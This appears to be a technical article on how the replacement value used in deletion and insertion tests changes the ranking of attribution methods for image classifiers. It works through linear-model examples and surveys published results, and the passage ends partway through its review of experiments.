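# How the replacement value in deletion tests changes the ranking of attribution methods

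## How deletion tests score an attribution map

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared methods that score how much each pixel of an image contributed to a classifier's output. They overwrote the highest-scored pixels and recorded how far the classifier's confidence fell. Of these methods, gradient times input ranked first when they overwrote the pixels with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP ranked first when they used random colours on the same network and images.

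An attribution method takes a trained model, an input and one of the model's outputs, and gives each feature of the input a number for its contribution to that output. The features are words in a text, and pixels or small blocks of pixels in an image. For an image, the numbers laid out in the image's shape form a saliency map, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap. The many existing methods produce different maps for the same prediction.

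Nobody has a correct map to check an attribution map against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which features mattered to the model would not need to estimate them. Human judgement is a poor substitute. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the example of a map that highlights the road in a picture of a car. The map scores badly against a hand-drawn box around the car, but it is right if the network has learned to infer cars from roads. Researchers want to measure faithfulness (or fidelity, in some papers), which is how well a map reflects what the model uses. The deletion test is the most common way to measure it. The test is also called pixel flipping because an early version for black-and-white images removed a pixel by flipping it to the opposite value.

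### The attribution methods that recur

In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for one class and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$.

- Saliency, also called the gradient method or sensitivity analysis, takes the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, usually without its sign: how much the output would move if the pixel changed slightly.
- Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the pixel's value. In a linear model the product is exactly what the pixel adds to the output.
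- Integrated gradients starts from a reference input $x'$, often a black image, and follows a straight line to the real image, summing gradients on the way: $(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean.
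- Guided backpropagation computes a gradient too, but at each rectified linear unit (a neuron that outputs zero for any negative input) it passes a signal back only where both the signal and the neuron's input are positive.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the neurons one layer down, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels, whose scores then add up to the output.
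- Deep Taylor decomposition also works backwards through the layers. It measures relevance from a root point, an input where the function is zero, and gives no negative scores.
- SHAP approximates the Shapley value from game theory: the change in output when a feature joins a subset of the other features, averaged over all subsets with fixed weights.
- Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records how far the output falls at each position.
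- RISE hides parts of the image behind thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's output for the image behind it.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different computations. Hooker and colleagues compute SmoothGrad-Squared as the mean of the squared gradients, whereas *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines it as the square of the mean gradient. This difference can change the order of the pixels, which is all a deletion test uses. The square of the mean ranks pixels by the size of their average gradient. The mean of the squares equals the squared mean plus the variance, so a pixel whose gradient swings between large positive and large negative values can rank at the top. The number of noisy copies also varies. Hooker and colleagues average 15, while *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) reports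 that SmoothGrad's inventors recommend 50.

### The test step by step

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, gave the test its general form. The experimenter computes the map once, sorts the features from highest score to lowest, and removes the first $k$. An ordinary image classifier needs a value at every position, so the experimenter removes features by replacing their values with others, called the removal baseline. The experimenter then feeds the altered image to the model, records the score for the original class, and repeats with a larger $k$. Plotting these class scores against $k$ gives a curve, which is summarised in one number by an area.

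Samek and colleagues removed blocks of 9×9 pixels, 100 blocks per image, which came to 15.7% of its area. They gave every pixel in a block a random colour and ran each image ten times to even out the randomness. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the untouched image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, and $L$ is the total number of removals. The angle brackets stand for the average over all test images. Suppose the class score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in three steps. The drops from the start are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and AOPC is their average, 0.425. A map that picked less important pixels might give scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, for an AOPC of 0.175.

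This order of removal is called most relevant first (MoRF), and under it a higher AOPC is better. Under the opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF), a lower AOPC is better, because removing the pixels that a faithful map ranks lowest should barely change the output. Some papers call these orders MIF and LIF, for most and least influential first. The sign of the scores matters under LeRF. Gradient times input and SHAP can give negative scores, and Tomsett and colleagues removed the most negative pixels first, before those with scores near zero. Saliency and deep Taylor decomposition give no negative scores, so their least relevant pixels are the ones with scores near zero.

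Many papers instead report the area under the curve, as Petsiuk and colleagues do, and a lower value is better for MoRF deletion. The area ranks maps the same way as AOPC, because AOPC is the starting value $f(x^{(0)})$, which is the same for every map, minus the average height of the curve.

Other settings differ from paper to paper. Tomsett and colleagues removed single pixels, up to 100 of the 1,024 in a small image, and tracked the probability of the top class. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, stopped at 15% of the pixels, arguing that images drift further from real data as more pixels are removed, and tracked the raw class score before its conversion into a probability. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, went up to 45% in steps of 5% and tracked accuracy over 5,000 images. Two published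 rankings can therefore disagree for reasons other than the removal baseline, and only an experiment that holds the other settings fixed can isolate the baseline's effect.

### Insertion

Insertion reverses this process, starting from an image in which replacement values fill every position and restoring the original pixels, most relevant first. A curve that rises faster scores better. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced insertion alongside deletion as a complementary measure.

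If both tests use the same removal baseline, though, insertion is LeRF deletion in reverse. Suppose a map ranks an image's four features A, B, C, D. Insertion starts with an empty image and adds A, B, C and D in turn. LeRF deletion starts with the full image and removes D, C, B and A in turn, so the model receives the same five images in the opposite order and the area is the same. Gevaert and colleagues state this identity for tests that run to the last feature (their two sums differ only in which endpoint image they count). The identity fails for tests that stop early. An insertion test that ends with 45% of the pixels restored, as in Nielsen and colleagues' experiments, uses only images with more than half of their content replaced, whereas LeRF deletion over the same range uses images that are mostly intact.

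Common practice also breaks the identity by using a different removal baseline for each test. Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to zero for deletion and start insertion from a blurred copy of the image. They chose blur for insertion because a classifier may classify a restored region with an oval outline as a balloon when the canvas is plain. A blurred canvas avoids these misleading sharp edges, and it raised the insertion scores of all methods. Blur did not work for deletion because a good classifier fills in a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) also defines separate masking functions for insertion and deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) starts insertion from a black image and prefers deletion, whose test images stay closer to the original.

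The usual pair of scores differs in the order of removal and often in the replacement value. When both differ and each score ranks a different method first, the scores cannot show which difference is responsible.

### What goes into the gap

The removal baselines in use range from a constant to the output of a generative model.

| Removal baseline | Effect on a patch |
|---|---|
| Zero | Every pixel gets the value 0, which is black on the raw colour scale and the average colour on a standardised one. |
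| Dataset mean | The patch turns into a flat area of average colour. Pixels that were already close to the average hardly change. |
| Uniform random colour | Each pixel gets its own random colour, so the patch looks like coloured static. Content and links to neighbouring pixels disappear, but fine, high-contrast detail comes in. |
| Added noise | Random amounts shift the existing values. The original shows through if the noise is weak. |
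| Blur | Fine detail goes; coarse shapes and colours stay. |
| Local mean or shuffling | The local mean fills the patch with the average of its own neighbourhood. Shuffling keeps the patch's pixels and scrambles their positions. |
| Patch from another image | Real texture with unrelated content takes over, usually with a visible seam. |
| Inpainting | An algorithm or generative model paints a plausible continuation of the surroundings, which can bring back the very thing the test meant to remove. |

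Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, divide replacements by whether they depend on the image being tested. Replacements that are independent of the image include the dataset mean and a patch from a random training image. Image-dependent replacements include a flat colour already present in the image and inpainting, either by a classical algorithm that extends neighbouring pixels or by a diffusion model (a generative network that builds an image by removing noise step by step).

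Samek and colleagues wanted a replacement that destroys information without adding false structure or moving the image far from real data, but these aims conflict. They tried four replacements on LRP maps for photographs of scenes and judged each by the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves, since a good replacement should lower the model's score when it covers relevant regions and have little effect elsewhere. Blur failed to remove information, and the MoRF curve stayed fairly flat. A constant replacement, the average colour at each location, did not lower the score abruptly either. Two kinds of random colour produced much wider gaps. Because all the maps came from LRP, the comparison tests how thoroughly each replacement erases a region, not how the choice of replacement would change the ranking of competing methods.

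The first two rows of the table are often the same replacement. Most image pipelines standardise each colour value $v$ to $(v-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the dataset mean and standard deviation. A pixel of exactly average colour becomes 0, while a black pixel becomes −2 if the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25. Setting pixels to zero therefore makes them the average colour if it is done after standardisation and black if it is done before, so two papers that both report "zero" may have used different replacements. Tomsett and colleagues and Gevaert and colleagues both note that their mean replacement amounts to setting standardised pixels to zero.

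"Baseline" is similarly confusing, because the literature uses it for three unrelated things. The removal baseline is part of the test and supplies the values that replace removed pixels. The reference input is part of the attribution method. It is the black or grey image from which integrated gradients starts, and changing it changes the map itself. A control map is ranked alongside the attribution methods but ignores the model. Tomsett and colleagues used two controls, the average result of 100 random pixel orders and a Sobel filter, which marks edges. If an attribution method does not outperform these controls, the test provides no evidence that its maps reflect the model.

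### Comparing two rankings

When a change of removal baseline reshuffles the methods, Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the change. For $n$ methods it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. Let a test with the dataset mean order four methods A, B, C, D from best to worst. If random colours give the same order, $\rho$ is 1. If they give B, A, C, D, two methods have each moved by one place, the squares sum to 2, and $\rho$ is 0.8. The order B, D, A, C gives 0, and the full reversal D, C, B, A gives −1.

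The winner has changed in this example, even though a value of 0.8 suggests close agreement. Swapping the last two methods instead of the first two would also give 0.8. With only four methods, a value this high is not hard to reach by chance, since four of the 24 possible orders, or one in six, give 0.8 or higher.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

A network learns from ordinary photographs, so an image full of grey squares or coloured static is out-of-distribution (unlike the training data), and the network's output on it may be arbitrary. A deletion curve may therefore fall because the model lost information it relied on, or because it is reacting to the replacement. Hooker and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant, its accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A random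 order uses no knowledge of the model, so a steep curve alone is weak evidence for a map. The replacement also may not affect all methods equally, since a map with scattered top pixels leaves a different pattern of artefacts from one that selects a compact region.

Hooker and colleagues address this problem by retraining the model on images that contain the replacement value. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the top-ranked fraction of pixels with the mean colour in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. The attribution method whose deletions lower accuracy the most ranks first. With 90% of pixels replaced at random, the new networks still reached 63.53% accuracy. Hooker and colleagues also used a small artificial dataset in which 4 of 16 features were informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the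 worst possible ranking, which removed the useless features first. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features began to be removed. Retraining takes more computing time, and both Nielsen and colleagues and Gevaert and colleagues object that the network being tested is no longer the one that the maps explain. The new network may learn to use pixels that the old one ignored, so the gap between 0.5% accuracy without retraining and 63.53% with it is not a clean measure of the artefact. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) cautions that the new network can also pick up cues from the positions of the missing pixels.

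## Theory: each replacement value favours a different attribution method

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight whatever the feature's value. It therefore applies the same rule to a grey patch as to real content, and the problem of unfamiliar inputs does not arise. If changing the replacement value still changes which attribution method ranks first in a linear model, unfamiliar inputs cannot be the only cause of ranking reversals.

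### The best deletion order

Take the model $f(x) = w\cdot x + c$ with $n$ features. Replacing feature $i$ by the value $b_i$ lowers the output by

$$d_i = w_i(x_i - b_i),$$

whichever other features have already gone. A negative $d_i$ means that the output rises. If a method's map removes the features in the order $\pi(1), \pi(2), \dots, \pi(n)$, the outputs after each removal add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\big(x^{(k)}\big) = n f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} (n-j+1)\, d_{\pi(j)}.$$

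Removing the first feature lowers all $n$ outputs in the sum, while removing the last lowers only one. A lower sum is better, so the features with the largest $d_i$ should be removed first. Swapping two adjacent features that are out of order reduces the sum by the difference between their values of $d$. This is a case of the rearrangement inequality. The sorted order also gives the lowest possible output after every removal, so it remains the best order in a test that stops early.

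Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, prove the same for every additive model, meaning one that sums a separate function of each feature. They extend the result to increasing functions of an additive model, such as logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability using an S-shaped curve. The curve shrinks some drops more than others, but an input with a higher sum still gets a higher probability.

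In an additive model, deletion and insertion also rank methods identically if both use the same removal baseline. The deletion and insertion sums add up to $n(f(x) + f(b))$ for every order, so the method that scores best on deletion also scores best on insertion. The common pairing of zeros for deletion with blur for insertion can make the rankings differ even in a linear model, because $d_i$ depends on the baseline.

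Several attribution methods reduce to short formulas in the linear case:

| Attribution method | Score of feature $i$ |
|---|---|
| Saliency with its sign, SmoothGrad | $w_i$ |
| Gradient times input | $w_i x_i$ |
| Integrated gradients with reference input $x'$ | $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ |
| Occlusion of one feature at a time with value $b_i$ | $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ |
| Shapley value with absent features set to $b$ | $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ |
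| RISE with hidden pixels set to zero | a constant plus $(1-p)\,w_i x_i$, where $p$ is the chance that a mask keeps a pixel |

With zero as the removal baseline, the best order sorts features by $w_i x_i$. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero reference input, occlusion with zeros, and RISE all tie for the best score because they produce this order. RISE adds a constant, but it is the same for every feature and doesn't change the order. Saliency and SmoothGrad score worse unless the weights happen to give the same order. With any other removal baseline $b$, the best order sorts by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, which gradient times input matches only by coincidence.

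### A worked example

Let the weights be $w = (1, 2, 3)$ and the input $x = (0.9, 0.4, 0.2)$, in standardised units where 0 is the average colour. Let $c = 0$. The output starts at 2.3. Gradient times input scores the features 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so the test removes them in the order 1, 2, 3. Saliency scores each feature by its weight, so the test removes them in the order 3, 2, 1.

With 0 as the replacement value, gradient times input produces the outputs 1.4, 0.6 and 0, which sum to 2.0. Saliency produces 1.7, 0.9 and 0, which sum to 2.6, so gradient times input scores better because its sum is lower. With −1, a dark colour, gradient times input produces 0.4, −2.4 and −6.0, which sum to −8.0. Saliency produces −1.3, −4.1 and −6.0, which sum to −11.4, so saliency scores better.

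| Replacement value | $d_1, d_2, d_3$ | Sum for gradient times input | Sum for saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | **2.0** | 2.6 |
| −1 (dark) | 1.9, 2.8, 3.6 | −8.0 | **−11.4** |
| +1 (bright) | −0.1, −1.2, −2.4 | **12.0** | 16.6 |

The model, the input and both attribution maps are the same in every row. For a replacement value $b$ shared by all three features, saliency's sum minus that of gradient times input is $0.6 + 4b$, so the ranking of the two methods reverses at $b = -0.15$. If the dataset mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a raw value of 0.46, a grey barely darker than the mean. The gap between the sums grows as the replacement gets darker or brighter than this grey.

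A very dark replacement makes $x_i$ almost irrelevant, and the best removal order approaches the order of the weights, largest first. With a very bright replacement, the best order approaches the reverse. Saliency benefits from the dark replacement here only because all the weights are positive. Researchers usually drop the sign of the gradient, which ranks a feature with a large negative weight near the top. Darkening that feature would raise the output, so unsigned saliency would remove it far too early.

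### Noise

Whether noise favours saliency depends on the mean of the noise. If the experimenter adds a random amount $\xi$ to each feature instead of replacing it, the output changes by $w_i\xi$. This change doesn't depend on the original value $x_i$, only on the noise and the weight, which is what saliency measures. The direction of the expected change, however, depends on the mean of the noise.

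Suppose the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/2. Each removal then raises the expected output by $w_i/2$. Saliency has the worst possible order because it removes the largest weights first, which raises the curve as early as possible and gives the largest area. In the example, its expected outputs are 3.8, 4.8 and 5.3, which sum to 13.9. Gradient times input gives 2.8, 3.8 and 5.3, which sum to 11.9. This is the best order, but only because the scores for this input happen to rank the features in the reverse order of their weights.

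With noise of mean −1/2, the sums are −0.1 for saliency and 1.9 for gradient times input, so saliency ranks higher. With noise of mean zero, every deletion order has an expected sum of 6.9, so the test cannot distinguish between the methods. A real test with a few random draws would still produce a ranking, but it would be due to chance alone.

Replacing a feature with a random value differs from adding noise to it. In a linear model, random replacement has the same expected effect as replacing the feature with the mean of the random values. Random colours centred on the dataset mean should therefore produce the same ranking of methods as the dataset mean, once the experimenter averages over enough draws.

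### Methods that share the test's replacement value

Many attribution methods also compute their scores by removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 such methods, each by how it removes features, what model behaviour it explains and how it summarises a feature's influence. Occlusion and RISE set removed pixels to zero. Versions of SHAP average the model's output over replacement values drawn from the data. Other methods blur the removed region or extend neighbouring pixel values into it.

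These built-in replacements matter because occlusion and the deletion test can compute the same number. If both use the value $b$ and the same patches, a feature's occlusion score equals the drop in output that the deletion test records when that feature is removed first. Occlusion therefore picks the best first removal in any model, and in a linear model it also picks the best feature at every later step.

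Shapley values average a feature's effect over many sets of other features, so they are less closely tied to the first step, but they still depend on the replacement value. The usual argument for them is that only one way of dividing up the output satisfies certain fairness axioms. Blücher and colleagues point out that several different Shapley values still exist in practice, because the axioms apply only after someone has decided what the model outputs when features are absent.

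The reference input in integrated gradients has the same role as a replacement value, although the method removes nothing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses this to explain a known blind spot. With a black reference input, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so integrated gradients gives no importance to the black parts of a killer whale in an image. A deletion test that blacks out pixels cannot detect this error, because blacking out a black pixel changes nothing, but a test that replaces pixels with grey could.

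The article also reports tests of reference inputs on Inception V4, an image classifier, using 1,000 correctly classified photographs. One test replaced the top-ranked pixels with the dataset mean, and the other replaced them with a blurred copy. References drawn from training images or from uniform noise outperformed most others in both tests. A blurred reference did equally well in the blur test, which used the same blur width as the reference. This fits the linear model's prediction, though it is a single comparison. The article leaves open whether a noise reference would gain in the same way from a test that uses noise, or a training-image reference from a test that pastes in other images.

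Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train an attribution method directly on the test. Their method, Ra-NEM, is a small network that predicts an attribution map for a fixed classifier. During training, a random number of top-ranked pixels are kept and the rest are replaced with zeros, blur or random noise. Maps are rewarded when the kept pixels preserve the classifier's output. The evaluation score was the insertion area with blur minus the deletion area with zeros, so both replacement values in the evaluation had also been used in training.

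Across four classifiers and 1,000 photographs, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, so training directly on the score does not guarantee first place. Møller and colleagues then varied the replacement value for these three methods on one classifier. Ra-NEM stayed ahead of RISE, and RISE ahead of integrated gradients, with noise, zeros and blur. Ra-NEM's lead over RISE was 0.199 with zeros and 0.063 with blur. Because Ra-NEM had trained with all three replacement values, the stable order is only weak evidence of how it would rank with a fourth. Ra-NEM's maps also changed the least when small amounts of noise were added to the input, a measure that uses no replacement value.

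*BEE*, by Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, states that there is no consensus on the right metric or reference input. Its method explores different reference inputs to adapt explanations to the chosen metric. Such a method's high score partly reflects how well it fits the test.

### A biased test, or different questions

The linear model has no neutral replacement value. Every $b$ produces some best order, and any method that sorts by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ wins. Choosing zero out of habit may bias the deletion test towards methods that have zero built in, but no other value would make the test neutral.

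The alternative is to treat each replacement value as part of the question. The correct answer to "how much does the output depend on this feature being $x_i$ instead of $b_i$?" is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, which should change with $b_i$. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient whose level is zero. Compared with a reference of zero, the patient's blood sugar has no importance, although that level would be fatal. Compared with a typical patient's level, it could explain the whole prediction. Zero does not mean "unknown" here, and someone who wants to know why the patient is at risk needs the comparison with a typical patient.

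Hama and colleagues argue that the right replacement value depends on the goals of the study and on the strengths and weaknesses of the model. They illustrate this with an adversarial image, in which a few pixels have been altered to change the classifier's answer. A deletion test that moves from the original towards the adversarial image shows that a handful of pixels decide the class, while an insertion test that starts from a blurred copy of the original may show that the class depends on many pixels. They regard both results as correct because the tests measure different things. For tabular data, they often compare two real cases, such as two houses with different prices, so the replacement values have an obvious meaning.

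Covert and colleagues argue that the choices are not equally good, because only one way of removing features agrees with the standard axioms of probability. It draws the missing values from their conditional distribution, given the remaining features. If a model outputs the probability of a class given all the features, averaging its output over these draws gives the probability of the class given only the remaining ones. They show that several other removal methods approximate this one. On their account, anyone who sets pixels to zero needs a reason to think zero is a good approximation.

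When features are correlated, conditional replacement can make the output fall most when a feature the model ignores is deleted. Suppose a model's output is its first feature, $f(x) = x_1$, and a second feature that the model ignores has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Both are standardised and normally distributed, and both equal 1 for the input in question. Deleting the first feature replaces it with its expected value given the second, 0.9, so the output falls by only 0.1. Deleting the second feature as well lowers the expected value of the first to 0, so the output falls by another 0.9. With a fixed replacement of 0, deleting the first feature would have caused the entire fall.

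The conditional result correctly shows what information the input carries about the class, since the second feature does carry most of that information, but it is misleading about what the model computes. Blücher and colleagues describe the main alternative, which is to draw the missing values without regard to the remaining features. This breaks the correlation and permits a causal reading of the result, but it also creates combinations that do not occur in real data. The axioms of probability do not determine which of the two purposes a deletion test should serve.

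The algebra supports the second view, that different replacement values correspond to different questions, but it does not justify the usual comparison of methods. Few people who ask why a network classified an image as a goldfinch want to know how its output would change if the bird's pixels were exactly the average colour of ImageNet. When a method wins under one replacement value, the result supports a claim about that comparison, but the method must also win under other reasonable replacements to support a claim that it is more faithful in general.

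### Where the linear model stops being a guide

In a deep network, the effect of removing a feature depends on which others have already been removed, and this weakens the advantage of using the same replacement in the attribution method and the test. Hama and colleagues construct an example with three features, reversed here to suit deletion. Removing feature 1, 2 or 3 alone lowers the output by 3, 2 or 1. Removing either feature 1 or feature 2 also disables part of what the other contributes, so removing both lowers the output by 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so both they and occlusion, which measures the effect of removing each feature alone, rank the features 1, 2, 3. Removing the features in that order gives total falls of 3, 3.5 and 4.5 after each step. The order 1, 3, 2 does better, with falls of 3, 4 and 4.5, even though both methods use exactly the same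 replacement as the test.

When features interact, no single removal order may be best at every step. For example, a network might recognise a bird from either of its wings. Removing one wing lowers the score by 1, removing both lowers it by 6, and removing the beak lowers it by 3 regardless of what else has been removed. The best single removal is the beak, but the best pair is the two wings, so the best order can depend on how many features the test removes. Møller and colleagues define monotonicity as the condition that the best set of $n$ features always lies inside the best set of $n+1$. Additive models satisfy this condition, but Møller and colleagues concede that it is arguably unrealistic for many real models.

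The attribution methods also differ more in a deep network than in a linear model. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so SmoothGrad and saliency coincide there. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that the class score of Inception V4 rises steeply near the reference input and levels off well before the real image. The gradient at the real image can therefore be tiny for pixels the network relies on heavily. Saliency and gradient times input use only that gradient, while integrated gradients also uses the gradients from the steep part, so two methods that tie in the linear case may score very differently.

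The linear model's prediction that random colours should act like their average also fails. Samek and colleagues found that random colours lowered a deep network's score far more effectively than the average colour did, because the network responds to their texture as well as their mean. Two replacements that are equivalent in a linear model may therefore favour different attribution methods in a deep network, and the algebra can't be used to estimate how often the winner changes or by how much.

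## Image experiments: changing only the replacement value

In three experiments on image classifiers, researchers kept the network, images and attribution maps fixed and changed only the replacement value. In each experiment, this change put a different attribution method first. Other studies measured how closely scores or rankings agree across replacement values, and found anything from near agreement to almost none. Much of this variation depends on what each study correlates and whether it removes single pixels or whole patches.

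### Flat colour against noise

Tomsett and colleagues ran their comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a small convolutional network that classified 86% of the test images correctly, and tested four methods on all 10,000 test images: saliency, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. They used the output of a Sobel edge filter as a control map.

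Under MoRF, gradient times input ranked first when the replacement value was the dataset mean, and SHAP ranked first when it was random colours. Lower in the ranking, saliency and deep Taylor decomposition were indistinguishable with the mean, but saliency ranked higher with random colours. Because there were so many images, the confidence intervals around the average scores were very narrow. Another sample of similar photographs would therefore probably give much the same averages, even though the ranking varies widely from image to image.

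The result for the mean agrees with the linear model, but the result for random colours doesn't. Uniform random colours average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the CIFAR-10 average is between 0.45 and 0.49 in each channel. Because these averages are so close, the ranking should hardly have changed under the linear model.

Tomsett and colleagues explain part of the difference by how each replacement value affects edges. Suppose a map gives its highest scores to the outline of a white horse against a dark field. If the test fills the outline with grey, the boundary between horse and field stays visible, with less contrast, whereas random colours break it up. Deep Taylor maps resemble edge maps, and they and the Sobel filter both scored better under MoRF with random colours than with the mean. This explains why deep Taylor decomposition did so poorly with the mean, but not why SHAP overtook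 gradient times input.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, found a larger shift on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They compared LRP, saliency and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs on partly hidden copies of the image. Lower scores are better here:

| Attribution method | Uniform noise | Blur |
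|---|---|---|
| Saliency | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** |

LRP moved from last place to first, while saliency stayed ahead of Kernel SHAP. The scores have no confidence intervals, but LRP's improvement of 5.9 points is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods under either replacement. Most of the change in ranking comes from LRP, since Kernel SHAP's score changed by less than one point.

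### Removing the least relevant pixels first

Under LeRF, Tomsett and colleagues found the same order with the mean and with random colours. The Sobel filter and deep Taylor decomposition had the best scores, SHAP came third and gradient times input came last. This agreement is weak evidence that LeRF is the more dependable test, because the order is roughly the opposite under MoRF and the Sobel filter is a control map computed without the network.

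Edge-like maps do well under LeRF because they give low scores to large areas of even colour, such as sky. Replacing those areas with the dataset mean removes little information that the network uses, so the class score stays high. For gradient times input and SHAP, LeRF first removes the pixels with the most negative scores. Removing these pixels, which count against the class, should raise its score, but the network already gave 59% of the test images a probability above 0.99, which left almost no room for a rise. Both methods did worse than a random order on the full test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images that the network classified with a probability of 0.8 or less.

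Blücher and colleagues found that changing the replacement can reverse a ranking under LeRF as well. They compared integrated gradients (IG), LRP and saliency on ImageNet photographs, filling the gaps either with patches from random training images or with the output of a diffusion model. The methods appear here from best to worst:

| Replacement | MoRF | LeRF |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from training images | IG, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, IG |
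| Diffusion inpainting | LRP, saliency, IG | IG, LRP, saliency |

LRP beats saliency in all four cases. Integrated gradients comes either first or last, and changing either the replacement or the removal order moves it from one to the other. The rank correlation between the two resulting rankings is −0.5. A paper that used training patches with MoRF and one that used diffusion with LeRF would report the same ranking, and a reader could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

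The pattern in the table plausibly arises because some replacements lower the class probability faster than others. Blücher and colleagues measured this by removing patches in random order. The probability falls steeply when the replacements are patches from other photographs, because these add evidence for other classes. It falls much more slowly with diffusion inpainting.

The average height of this random curve limits how far a good map can beat a random order. If the average is 0.2, a map can beat it by at most 0.2 under MoRF and 0.8 under LeRF, since the class probability lies between 0 and 1. If the average is 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. The limit is therefore low for training patches under MoRF and for diffusion under LeRF, and integrated gradients ranks first in both cases. In the other two cases, where the limit is higher, LRP ranks first, followed by saliency and then integrated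 gradients.

Blücher and colleagues also checked how this limit affects the spread between methods. Across their test settings, the average gap between the methods' curves correlated with the height of the random curve at 0.88 under MoRF and −0.92 under LeRF. They use this to argue for the symmetric relevance gain, a score that combines both removal orders. A wide gap means that a test separates the methods clearly, which is a reason to give the two roomier cases more weight, but the test may still rank the methods in the wrong order.

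### Correlated scores can hide a reversal

Gevaert and colleagues drew a more reassuring conclusion. They tested 14 attribution methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets, using the dataset mean, blur and uniform random values as replacements. On ImageNet, where the network was a ResNet-18, they reported these correlations between the scores:

| Test | Mean and blur | Mean and random | Blur and random |
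|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF deletion | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| LeRF deletion | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, most relevant first | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

They found similar values on the other datasets and concluded that different replacements mostly give redundant information. They recommend choosing the replacement that makes most sense for the data instead of measuring with many.

Gevaert and colleagues calculated these figures by taking one attribution method at a time, correlating its scores on individual images under two replacements, and averaging the correlations over the methods. A high value means that images with high scores under one replacement also tend to have high scores under the other. The figures do not compare rankings of methods, which can reverse completely even when the correlations are high.

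Suppose lower scores are better. With the mean as the replacement, method A scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three images, and method B scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With random colours, A gets B's scores and B gets A's. Each method's scores rise in the same order across the images under both replacements, so both correlations are 1. Yet A beats B on every image with the mean and loses on every image with random colours.

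Tomsett and colleagues calculated the same kind of correlation between MoRF scores using the mean and MoRF scores using random colours. It was 0.77 for SHAP, 0.71 for gradient times input, 0.62 for saliency, 0.58 for deep Taylor decomposition and 0.57 for the Sobel filter. These correlations are moderate to high, yet the top-ranked method in the same experiment changed with the replacement value.

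Such correlations may reflect how easily each image loses its class. They also report a correlation of 0.77 between SHAP's scores under MoRF and LeRF, although a high AOPC is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF. If the correlation reflected the quality of the maps, it should have been negative. Some images probably lose their class after almost any change, and these would get a high AOPC under both removal orders regardless of the map.

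In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ranked nine methods by their average score over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how well the rankings agreed under four replacements: black, white and two kinds of random value. The methods included integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, RISE and several class activation maps, which are coarser maps built from the network's internal layers. The comparison also included three control maps: random scores, a Sobel filter and a blob in the centre of the image.

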